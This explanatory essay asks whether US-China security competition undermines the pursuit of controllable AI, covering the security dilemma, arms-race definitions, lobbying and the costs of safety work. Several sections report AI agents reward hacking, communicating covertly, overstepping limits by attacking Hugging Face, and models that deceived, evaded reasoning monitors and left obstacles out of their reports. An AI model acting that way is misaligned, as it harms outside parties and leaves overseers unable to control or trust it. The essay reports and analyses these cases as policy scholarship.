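# Security competition between states and the pursuit of controllable AI

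## The claim and what governments mean by controllable AI

Security competition is rivalry in which states seek military, technological or economic strength because they fear what others could do with it. The two main rivals in artificial intelligence (AI) are the United States and China. Controllable AI does what its operators intend, and they can correct or stop it. Both governments say they want controllable AI, but it is an open question whether their rivalry leads them to build AI faster, and with fewer constraints, than that aim allows.

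On the morning of 24 September 2026, before a White House summit with the Chinese president Xi Jinping, Donald Trump posted that "Super Intelligence (SI)" would be a big topic of their talks, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is." He added, "That is China's position also. Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice (Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026). Hours later Xi stood beside him and said the two countries had the capability and the responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control". It was the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed the warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

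Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, notes that Trump's own Treasury secretary had just proposed a channel through which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents, so it is too simple to say that one leader wants control and the other does not. The leaders' language is also ambiguous. Prosecuting companies through a justice department is a form of control over AI, and Xi spoke of "human control" without specifying which humans, or control over what.

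Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, so the systems it covers change with every major release. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses a slightly higher standard, comparing AI with the most competent humans. It cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts who gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimated timelines have shortened quickly since then, and a few researchers hold that AGI has already arrived.

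Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a treaty to postpone it, defines it more strictly as AI "smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". The Trump administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, so Trump's post of 24 September was about AI in general, not only these hypothetical systems.

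Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can correct or stop them in time. The systems need not be conscious or malicious. Developers train many systems by rewarding them for results, and a capable system can find unintended ways to collect the reward. It can also behave well in training for reasons that no longer hold after deployment. Rendall and colleagues count loss of control as the third danger of an AI race. The first two, which past arms races also carried, are that a rival may overtake the state that started the race and that the race may end in war.

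### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The models ran as agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, and OpenAI put each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. Each agent had to break into a given program and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. Many of the tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models.

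Agents that were stuck on such tasks found that they could leave notes for one another through a shared service for installing software, and the notes grew into a message board. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety organization Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what followed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and that it held more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have been trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Most of them had already obtained the right string by cheating, but they assumed the scorer would also check how they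 got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorized but went ahead anyway.

An OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not realize that the board existed or what it meant. They had the shared service rebuilt, which unintentionally wiped the board, and the tests resumed. By 8 July, agents had set up a new board. An alert on 19 July led the company to begin stopping the runs.

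Agents acted against their operators' intentions for eleven days before OpenAI stopped them. This loss of control was temporary and occurred during a test for which the company had deliberately reduced its safeguards, so it falls short of the permanent loss that Rendall and colleagues fear. The investigators also had to delegate much of their reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. Still, OpenAI does not dispute the basic facts. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes more generally that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their testing environments.

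The causes OpenAI identified lie in how it trained and tested the models: a habit of cheating for reward, persistence on tasks that looked impossible, unauthorized communication, and agents that took on goals from other agents. None of these is a government's decision. The incident is good evidence that control can fail at a leading company, but no evidence that competition between states caused the failure, a claim that needs a separate argument.

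### The argument

The claim that rivalry works against control can be set out in four premises.

1. States answer to no higher authority, and each judges its security relative to its rivals.
2. States believe that a lead in AI would bring a large and lasting advantage.
3. Making AI controllable takes time or resources away from capability.
4. No state can be sure that a rival will hold back.

Therefore each state gives control less weight than it would without the rivalry, and less than it says it wants.

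Rendall and colleagues defend a closely related claim, warning that a contest to reach AGI risks "a race to the bottom on safety practices".

Scholars of international relations call the lack of any government above states "anarchy". Under anarchy, no higher authority protects a state that falls behind, so states care about their strength relative to others. American policy is framed in these relative terms. In June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on AI for the military and the intelligence agencies whose stated purpose is to keep "technical overmatch against our adversaries and strategic competitors". No fixed level of capability can satisfy that goal, because the level required changes whenever a competitor's capability does.

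The premise about a lasting advantage concerns what governments believe, so it can hold even if the belief is false. There is plenty of evidence for it in the United States. Trump promised in the same memorandum to secure a "decisive and enduring AI advantage", and he has proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The evidence is thinner for China, which Rendall and colleagues judge "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If they are right, the argument describes the United States better than China, though a state can race in response to what it imagines a rival is doing.

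In response to the July break-in, OpenAI delayed training runs for its most advanced models and moved computing power into monitoring what its agents write as they reason. It could have used that time and hardware to make models more capable. But some work on control also adds to capability, because a model that strays from its task is a bad product and would be a worse weapon. The argument weakens to the extent that control work adds to capability, and how much it does is an empirical question.

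Uncertainty about the rival comes partly from the technology. AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", as Rendall and colleagues put it, and tests of what a model can do are imprecise even for those who own the model. A government that cannot see whether a rival has slowed down has to guess, and when it speeds up as a precaution the rival has to guess in turn. (This is the security dilemma, in which one state's protection is another's threat.)

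The premises give a state a reason to move effort from control to speed, but they leave open how strong that reason is. A state also suffers from its own uncontrolled systems, and if its leaders feared that enough, they would hold back whatever the rival did. So the argument also has to assume that governments regard falling behind as worse, or more likely, than losing control. Rendall and colleagues find this plausible, since policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. It is harder to say whether it remains plausible after a summer in which hundreds of AI agents broke into a company. Companies do sometimes slow down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that his company had slowed its own AI development before and would do so again.

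The conclusion has two parts, which need different evidence. The first is that a state gives control less weight than it would without the rivalry. Showing this requires an estimate of what the state would have done without a rival, when its companies would still be competing for customers. The second is that the state gives control less weight than it says it wants to. Showing this requires comparing its words with its conduct, but a gap between them can also come from insincerity, slow administration or lobbying. The comparison also works only if "control" means the same thing when applied to each, and in government texts it often does not.

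### Four meanings of control

The meaning closest to an engineer's is technical control of a system's behaviour. In its June memorandum, the White House requires that AI for national security be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as people's ability to watch how a system runs and what results, and to "take corrective action as needed". Steerability is the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives. Controllable AI in the ordinary sense needs both. At OpenAI in July, steering failed first. Monitoring then failed because the people who could have acted did not know what their colleagues had seen.

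Xi Jinping's phrase "secure and controllable" covers both AI agents that escape human control and users who disobey the rules. He called for such AI in a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, according to the official account, the Chinese Consulate General in Chicago's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). He listed laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response as the means. In a single sentence, he gave the purposes as strengthening security, preventing abuse and malicious use, and keeping AI "always under human control".

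Control can also mean human control over the decision to use force. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, summarized its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons (Directive 3000.09) as requiring designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase leaves much open, above all what level is appropriate. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed the same standard in a draft defence bill that would also require that commanders can exercise "ultimate human responsibility", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. There is also some confusion about which weapons such rules cover. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely conflate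 semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous systems.

Governments also use "control" to mean their own authority over the companies that make AI and over what the models produce. In the June memorandum, the White House tells agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that "no commercial entity or adversary" can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though waivers of up to a year are possible. On content, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum lists a July 2025 order that bars the federal government from using AI models with "ideological biases or social agendas". Trump's "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" also refers to this kind of authority, because it concerns what the state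 can do to a company after the fact. That guardrail would not have stopped any of the agents in July.

The last meaning is national self-reliance. Chinese officials use the phrase *zizhu kekong*, usually translated as "independent and controllable", for chips and software that no foreign government can cut off or tamper with. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai says the conditions that Washington attaches to chip sales have heightened Chinese concern about tampering and hidden backdoors in the hardware. The White House also wants a supply chain "that cannot be severed in times of conflict". A chip that fully meets this demand may still run a model that nobody can steer.

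The break-in at Hugging Face shows how much these meanings can differ. Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, told the Security Council that when his team tried to defend itself with closed American models, the models' safeguards blocked the work. So the team used an open model from China, which it could run without a vendor's permission. The American developers used the safeguards as a form of technical control, to keep their models from helping attackers, but the safeguards also meant that someone else controlled the tools Delangue's team was trying to use while under attack.

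### A weapon that obeys

Suppose a state fields an autonomous weapon without testing it, because a rival already has one, and the weapon obeys its commander perfectly. Is the weapon under control?

The weapon can be controllable in three of the four senses. The commander decides every attack. The government owns the weapon outright, and no supplier can switch it off. No foreign power can withhold the parts if they come from domestic factories.

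Technical control is harder to judge in this case. The weapon does what its commander intends, but that doesn't make it correctable, since a missile may carry out every order and still offer no way to call it back. More important, nobody in the story knows that the weapon obeys. Before its first use, it looks exactly like a weapon that follows orders in good weather but attacks its own side when an enemy jams its sensors. A state that habitually fields untested weapons will sooner or later own both kinds. To match its rival, this state gave up its grounds for trusting the weapon, and it was lucky that this one obeyed.

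The Pentagon's directive deals with an obedient but untested weapon better than the phrase about human judgment would by itself. It also requires that a weapon have demonstrated its performance and reliability "under realistic conditions", which an untested weapon has not done, however well it obeys. It therefore matters a good deal whether both requirements survive. In the June memorandum Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid change, asking how the department would reduce the danger if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited the judgment of commanders (Gallego, 2026). His letter shows that a member of Congress took this possibility seriously, but it is not evidence that the department did any of these things. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes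 the memorandum as a turn from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". The White House text does lean that way, but it also requires rigorous testing.

### What rivalry strengthens

A government that fears a rival has good reason to want more authority over its AI companies and more self-reliance in its supply of chips. Both make it stronger in a conflict, and neither requires it to slow down as careful testing does. So we should expect competition to increase these two kinds of control even while it erodes technical control. Much of the June memorandum fits this pattern, including its limits on suppliers, its secure supply chain and its partnerships to protect American models from foreign copying. American export controls also give Beijing a stronger reason to build its own chips.

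Government authority over a model sometimes interferes with technical control of it. When OpenAI discovered what its agents had done, it stopped the runs and locked away the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of the one most responsible. If a developer found a similar fault in a model that the military already relied on, the terms the White House wants would prevent the developer from disabling or materially changing that model without the government's agreement. The rule is sensible in that no army wants a supplier to be able to turn off its equipment in a war. But the developer's staff, who understand the fault best, would have to wait for officials who understand it less.

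Secrecy has a similar effect. In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework under which the government reviews frontier models. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the group and its co-signers objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to these systems. Such a review may well improve safety, but outsiders who cannot read the terms cannot tell whether officials are checking that a model is controllable or mainly making sure they get it first.

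Rivalry can also help technical control. A hidden backdoor would let an enemy alter a system's behaviour, so a state that removes it gains both self-reliance and technical control. Fear of a rival can lead a state to fund research on control, and the White House tells agencies to prioritise work on steerability and controllability. The memorandum gives defence and intelligence officials 120 days to revise their purchasing rules so that the newest models reach them quickly, and the same 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. But it does not require the purchases to wait for the tests, and it sets no deadline for the research on controllability.

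## The security dilemma, and whether AI competition is an arms race

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. Under anarchy, where no authority stands above states, a state that fears attack builds up its power. Its neighbours cannot be sure that it only wants protection, so they prepare for the worst and build up theirs, which leaves the first state with stronger neighbours to fear. This can happen even if no state wants a war. Robert Jervis gave the idea its usual form in 1978, when he wrote that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe.

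Making a rival less secure isn't obviously a problem for a state, since a less secure rival may be easier to deter. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, takes up this objection from the political scientist Charles Glaser and answers that the problem is how the rival responds. If the rival arms too, both states may end up poorer and no safer, or facing a worse kind of war. Glaser himself holds that arming is sometimes still a state's best option, and that in other situations restraint or arms control would serve it better.

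Jervis used two variables to explain why the security dilemma is severe in some periods and mild in others. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage, that is, whether a state must spend more or less on defence than its rival spends on attack to hold it off. The second is whether observers can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. A state that builds only fortresses gives some proof that its intentions are defensive, because fortresses can't be used to invade a neighbour, but a state that builds tanks does not.

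| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Observers cannot tell the arms apart | Jervis's most dangerous case: states that only want safety have to arm as aggressors do | The dilemma remains, but a state can protect itself without frightening others much |
| Observers can tell the arms apart | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, though an aggressor still has good prospects | The safest case, with little reason to race |

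### A data centre from the outside

Nobody knows yet whether AI favours attack or defence. Rendall and colleagues collect the main fears. AI might help a state or a terrorist group to design new biological weapons, or help a state to find the submarines and mobile launchers that a nuclear power relies on to survive a first strike. It might also make possible a missile defence that lets nothing through, so that its owner could attack without fear of retaliation. James Fearon, a political scientist, replies that countermeasures could thwart these schemes and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome such measures. Even if Fearon is right, leaders who believe that attack has the advantage may be quick to strike in a crisis.

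AI does badly on Jervis's other variable, distinguishability. A data centre looks the same in satellite images whether it is used to analyse hospital scans or to select military targets, and a single general model can do both. In the Oxford master's thesis *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Kot (2025) uses "dual-use distinguishability" to mean how easily one state can separate the military uses of another's technology from the civilian ones. When it is low, a peaceful state has no good way to prove that it is peaceful, and a frightened neighbour may treat the whole technology as military.

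The technology alone does not determine how much other states fear the country that owns it. Taiwan has long dominated the making of advanced chips, and this troubles the United States much less than China's rise does. Kot therefore also considers how far the country's private firms must serve the state and how closely its civilian and military industries are joined.

The evidence is the history of American export controls on China. The United States kept a total embargo from the Korean War until 1971 because it believed anything China bought would end up helping its army. In the 1980s, when both countries saw the Soviet Union as an enemy, it even sold China torpedoes and factory equipment for artillery shells. After the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, it stopped selling arms but kept selling technology to civilians, so it had to distinguish civilian buyers from military ones. A 1996 rule on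 high-performance computers set the limit for sales without a licence three and a half times as high for Chinese civilian buyers as for military ones.

This approach became harder to defend as Xi Jinping made "military-civil fusion", the joining of civilian and military industry, a national strategy. Of the 273 firms known to have sold AI equipment to the Chinese military in 2020, about 61 per cent were private. Kot also counted the Chinese names on the Entity List, the American register of foreign organisations that need special permission to buy American technology, and used a language model to sort them by the government's stated reason for listing them. Between May 2019 and March 2025, the number listed for military use in China rose from 132 to 712, an increase that accounted for about two thirds of all Chinese additions. In October 2022 the United States went further and restricted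 sales of advanced chips and chip-making tools to all buyers in China. Kot concludes that American controls tightened as Americans came to see less difference between Chinese companies, the Chinese state and its army.

The record fits that conclusion, but it also fits a simpler one, that hostility produced both the controls and the belief that no Chinese firm is truly civilian. Kot raises this objection and admits that a single case can't rule it out. The 1980s seem to support the simpler explanation, because Washington did not then regard China as an enemy and did not much care which buyers were military. Americans may also have overestimated the ties between China's civilian and military sectors. According to official Chinese figures from 2016, fewer than 3.5 per cent of the relevant civilian firms did any military work, and some scholars think that the United States has fused the two sectors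 more deeply than China has. Kot doesn't examine how Beijing views American industry.

The export controls have the same ambiguity as the chips. Washington sees them as protecting a valuable asset, while Beijing sees them as an attempt to stop China from building an industry. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which harsher American measures lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan.

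### Wallace's conditions

A security dilemma can exist without an arms race. In an arms race, two or more sides build up military strength abnormally fast, each driven by the other. Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which Scharre uses, requires that the countries' foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other and that their capabilities be roughly comparable. Their military spending must also grow at abnormal rates at the same time, because of the military rivalry and not unrelated domestic forces. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation. In an arms race, it exceeds 10 per cent and can reach 20 or 25.

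Scharre granted that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions for an arms race on interdependent policies and comparable strength, but he thought AI clearly failed the condition on spending. Bloomberg Government had found about $5 billion for AI-related research and development in the American defence budget for fiscal 2020, or some 0.7 per cent of a total of more than $700 billion. Private companies spent far more, but mostly not on weapons. Scharre added that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, not a weapon.

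The budgets have grown since then. For fiscal 2026 the Trump administration requested $1.01 trillion for national defence, about 13 per cent more than the year before, and in January 2026 Trump called for $1.5 trillion in fiscal 2027. After inflation, the 2026 request comes close to Wallace's 10 per cent threshold, and the 2027 figure would far exceed it. China announced a rise of 7.2 per cent for 2025, but its published budget leaves out some military spending, so the true growth is uncertain. Wallace's definition requires abnormal growth on both sides, and on the announced figures only US spending is growing at an abnormal rate.

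AI spending is also too small to explain the size of these budgets. The Pentagon's 2026 request included $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, a little over 1 per cent of the total, and much of that was for drones. This figure isn't comparable with Bloomberg's, which counted research. AI spending looks more like a race when we consider its growth instead of its share. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), the Pentagon's request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 30 per cent a year. That is faster than any rate in Wallace's range, but he was measuring whole military budgets, and a new budget line often grows quickly because it starts small.

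Scharre's verdict on spending still holds, though his reason for leaving out private money has weakened now that the White House wants the newest models to reach the armed forces quickly. When the armed forces buy the same general models as everyone else, a company's data centre is partly a military asset, and no budget shows which part. AI's low distinguishability, which frightens rivals, also makes an AI arms race hard to measure. Kot accepts that the strict definition fails and keeps "arms race" as a metaphor for competition driven by fear of falling behind. That use is defensible, but it no longer separates a dangerous spiral from ordinary modernisation, which was the purpose of Wallace's definition.

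Wallace's condition about causes is harder to judge than his condition about spending. If American spending on AI grows partly because technology companies lobby for it, that part of the growth has a domestic cause and isn't an arms race by his definition, however fast it is.

### Testing under pressure

Scharre still thought the competition could do harm, because fear of being second to field a system could lead armed forces to skip tests. His main example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard. In April 2000 that hazard caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The programme manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests.

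The Osprey shows that a military in a hurry will cut tests even on an aircraft that carries its own people. But the hurry came from budget pressure, so the example doesn't show how often a foreign rival has the same effect. Scharre also notes that armed forces have strong reasons of their own to want equipment they can trust. A slow bureaucracy doesn't prevent such shortcuts, because it can still rush one stage of a project. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from conception to first deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

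He describes a second pressure, to fight faster. Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, asked in 2016 what the United States would do if its rivals used machines that made decisions faster than people, "even if they're bad". Each side might automate more to keep up, until neither could follow its own battle. Automated trades have caused similar sudden crashes in share markets, where regulators responded by halting trading when prices move too fast, but states have no regulator above them that could call such a halt.

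### What there is to win

When American politicians speak of an AI race, they may mean any of several contests, and winning means something different in each. Winning an arms race would mean gaining lasting military superiority, which is rare. Scharre's classic examples of arms races are the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914 and the nuclear race of the Cold War, and he notes that such races often bring little or no relative gain to either side.

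A race to invent has something more like a finish line. The winner is whoever first builds AGI, or superintelligence, and the value of winning depends on how long the lead lasts. A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, doubts that it would last long, because Chinese laboratories are close enough to follow and the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb either. If that is right, the winner would gain an advantage of a few months or years, which could still matter a great deal in a war but would not be permanent dominance. Katzke and Futerman (2025) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that the dominant view in American politics was that the country should keep a general technological advantage over China. They argue that it can do so without racing to superintelligence.

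In a race to adopt, countries compete to put AI to use across their economies. Scharre thinks industrialisation is an apt comparison for this kind of race. Between 1830 and 1890 Britain and Germany more than doubled their output per person, while Russia's rose by 7 per cent. China's share of the world's manufacturing fell from about a third in 1790 to 6 per cent in 1900. Differences that large eventually determine which countries are strong, but they build up over decades, and no single date decides the result. The country in second place also gets most of the benefit, since better hospitals in one country do not make hospitals worse in another. David Sacks, when he was Trump's adviser on AI, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", which turns adoption into a contest for market share.

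A government's chip policy is some evidence of which race it thinks it is in. A state might sell chips to its rival if it wanted the world to use its products, but not if it expected the first superintelligence to rule the world. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan with the tagline "Winning the Race". At about the same time, it decided to resume sales of certain Nvidia chips to China, as Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) recounts. It later allowed sales of a more powerful chip, the H200, there under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington has not consistently raced, which is true at least of the race to invent superintelligence. Sacks argued that it was better to have Chinese AI running on American chips than to push China into making its own, which makes sense if the race is for adoption.

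Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, sees less restraint. He describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, limited only by money and physical constraints. The dispute over whether AI competition is a race is mostly about the superpowers.

### Who built the story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, stated his position in the title of an article, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. In *The most dangerous fiction* (2026), he writes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He, Lu, Snell and Hashim develop the point in *When the chips are down* (April 2026). The Transformer article, by one of the four, sets out much of their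 evidence.

Some AI companies that call for more spending to compete with China stand to profit from it. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China. In the same period, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale won one worth $249 million. Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public funds to keep pace. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

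Firms have also invoked competition with China in debates over AI policy. When California considered a 2024 bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, linking it to requests on subjects from data centres to copyright. The paper also argues that Chinese policy does not fit the idea of a race to AGI, since the state's main AI plan is about adoption and does not mention AGI.

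This is good evidence about who spread the story and who gained from it, but weaker evidence that the story is false, because people with something to sell are sometimes right. Transformer itself reports that American alarm also came from Beijing's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The industry is also divided over policy. Anthropic has called for tighter controls on chip exports to China, while Nvidia calls the controls misguided, and both say that their policy is how America wins. Kot reviewed earlier work on whether companies drive the competition and found the evidence anecdotal and the idea untested. *When the chips are down* adds many more cases, but a list of cases can't show what Washington would have done without the lobbying.

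Private conversations suggest otherwise. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes reporters who covered the Biden White House and found officials "unusually blunt in private" in saying that every move aimed to keep China from getting there first. Officials who say the same thing in private as in public probably believe it, though they may have got the idea from people who stand to gain from it. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry with past groups that had inside knowledge and a stake in rivalry and exaggerated foreign threats.

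### Whether belief is enough

A mistaken belief that a race is under way can set off Herz's spiral and produce a real race. Suppose that neither government is racing, but American officials think that China is. They speed up their own work and cut off China's supply of chips. In response, Chinese officials conclude that the United States wants a decisive lead, and start the programme that the Americans had imagined. Each side can then cite the other's actions as proof that it was right.

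In 2018 Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of an AI race carries its own risks, whether or not a race exists, a point that *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) took up. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, essays published at Cambridge in June 2026 make a similar case, that the framing's accuracy matters less than its power to become self-fulfilling. Transformer reports that at a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, a Chinese participant said the American plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance", made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is the effect the argument predicts, though one remark cannot show that Chinese policy changed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a similar effect in the United States, arguing that talk of an arms race in Congress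 has led the country to sacrifice regulation.

Defenders of American policy reply, with some force, that a state cannot be sure of its rival's intentions, which can change faster than capabilities. Chinese leaders may have no wish to race to superintelligence today, but a new leader or a technical breakthrough could change that within a year. A government that had planned only for what Beijing says now would have no time to catch up. On this view, it matters little who first described the competition as a race. Graylin, who rejects much of Washington's strategy, still grants in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that both the competition and the risks are real.

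How much the reply justifies depends on how quickly China could change course. China has fewer advanced chips than the United States, and its AI companies have raised far less money. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion by early 2026, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. If a serious Chinese bid would take years of visible building, the United States could watch for it and respond when it came. Waiting is riskier if Chinese laboratories are only months behind and could close the gap by copying methods.

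A government can plan for the worst a rival might do without racing. It can guard its models against theft, track where advanced chips go and keep a reserve of computing power, all without asking its developers to skip tests. If it must plan for what could happen regardless of anyone's current intentions, it must also plan for what its own systems could do, since no developer can yet be sure how a much more capable model would behave.

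## Whether making AI controllable slows a state down

The claim that rivalry works against control depends on control taking time or resources away from capability. Otherwise, a state could have as much control as it liked and still keep up with a rival. Formal models of AI races usually assume this trade-off, but it is an empirical question, and some figures on it have been available since the summer of 2026.

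### What control costs

Many of the figures come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, a month after the company stopped the agents that had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The programs that monitor the models also use computing power, roughly a fifth as much as the activity they monitor. This applies to the training and testing of OpenAI's most capable models whenever they use tools, not to all of the company's computing.

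Staff time is harder to measure. Engineers reviewed the paused research jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume, and many were still paused in mid-August. When the monitors raise their most serious alarm, OpenAI expects staff to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company gave no figure for this and described it only as "great cost and delays to frontier research".

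Testing by outsiders takes time too. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity group got access to the model on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. The test could have delayed the release by at most the 22 days between access and release, and it may not have delayed it at all, because OpenAI was still changing the model's safeguards during that time.

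Limits on use often burden people other than those who impose them. In July, defenders at Hugging Face found that the safeguards in American models blocked their work. A government caused the longest delay among these examples. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* recounts that Baidu, a Chinese technology company, held back its chatbot Ernie for about six months while regulators completed a compulsory security assessment.

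### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It would also go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. People had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, then less than a month old, especially on tasks done without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). That expected improvement is closely related to the fault, because a model that works alone for longer has more chances to exceed its instructions.

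OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. It had planned to release the shelved model in October, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a successor to GPT-6 Astra, depending on the planned date. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). That comparison does not show how good the shelved model was, and OpenAI may have planned to release GPT-6.2 in November anyway.

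OpenAI withheld a model it distrusted, but the extra weeks did not produce a clearly better-behaved one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviews the safety report OpenAI published with the model it then released. On most alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend, the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. It was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good results less reassuring. Mowshowitz, who thought GPT-6 Astra was already badly aligned, takes the similar scores as a sign of lost ground.

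This is weak evidence about the position of the United States. A government that fears a war cares about what its laboratories can build and what its forces can use, and neither depends on what a subscriber can buy in October. Shelving a release does not erase the model or what its makers learned from it. The decision did not bind any other American company or stop OpenAI's own GPT-6.1 line. On 26 October, OpenAI published its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a sibling model, GPT-6.1 Terra.

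The August pause matters more to a state because it slowed the development of models, not only their sale. Even so, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra 16 days after announcing the pause. The company says the pause set it back against competitors and that a laboratory can fall behind if it alone holds back, according to the news summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI was arguing for rules that would also bind its competitors, so it had a reason to stress the harm. Still, the two episodes show that competition does not force a company to release everything it builds.

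### When control pays for itself

Commanders have trouble planning how to use a weapon if nobody knows what it will do. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. Commanders then told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby, so the weapon's unpredictability made it less useful for a time.

Something similar may hold in the economy. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, point out that people first adopted AI widely where they could check the results in seconds, as with chat, images and short pieces of code. As agents take on longer tasks, the ability to check their work becomes scarce, and a company that has it can use more of that work. By the same reasoning, a country that is good at checking AI's work would adopt AI faster.

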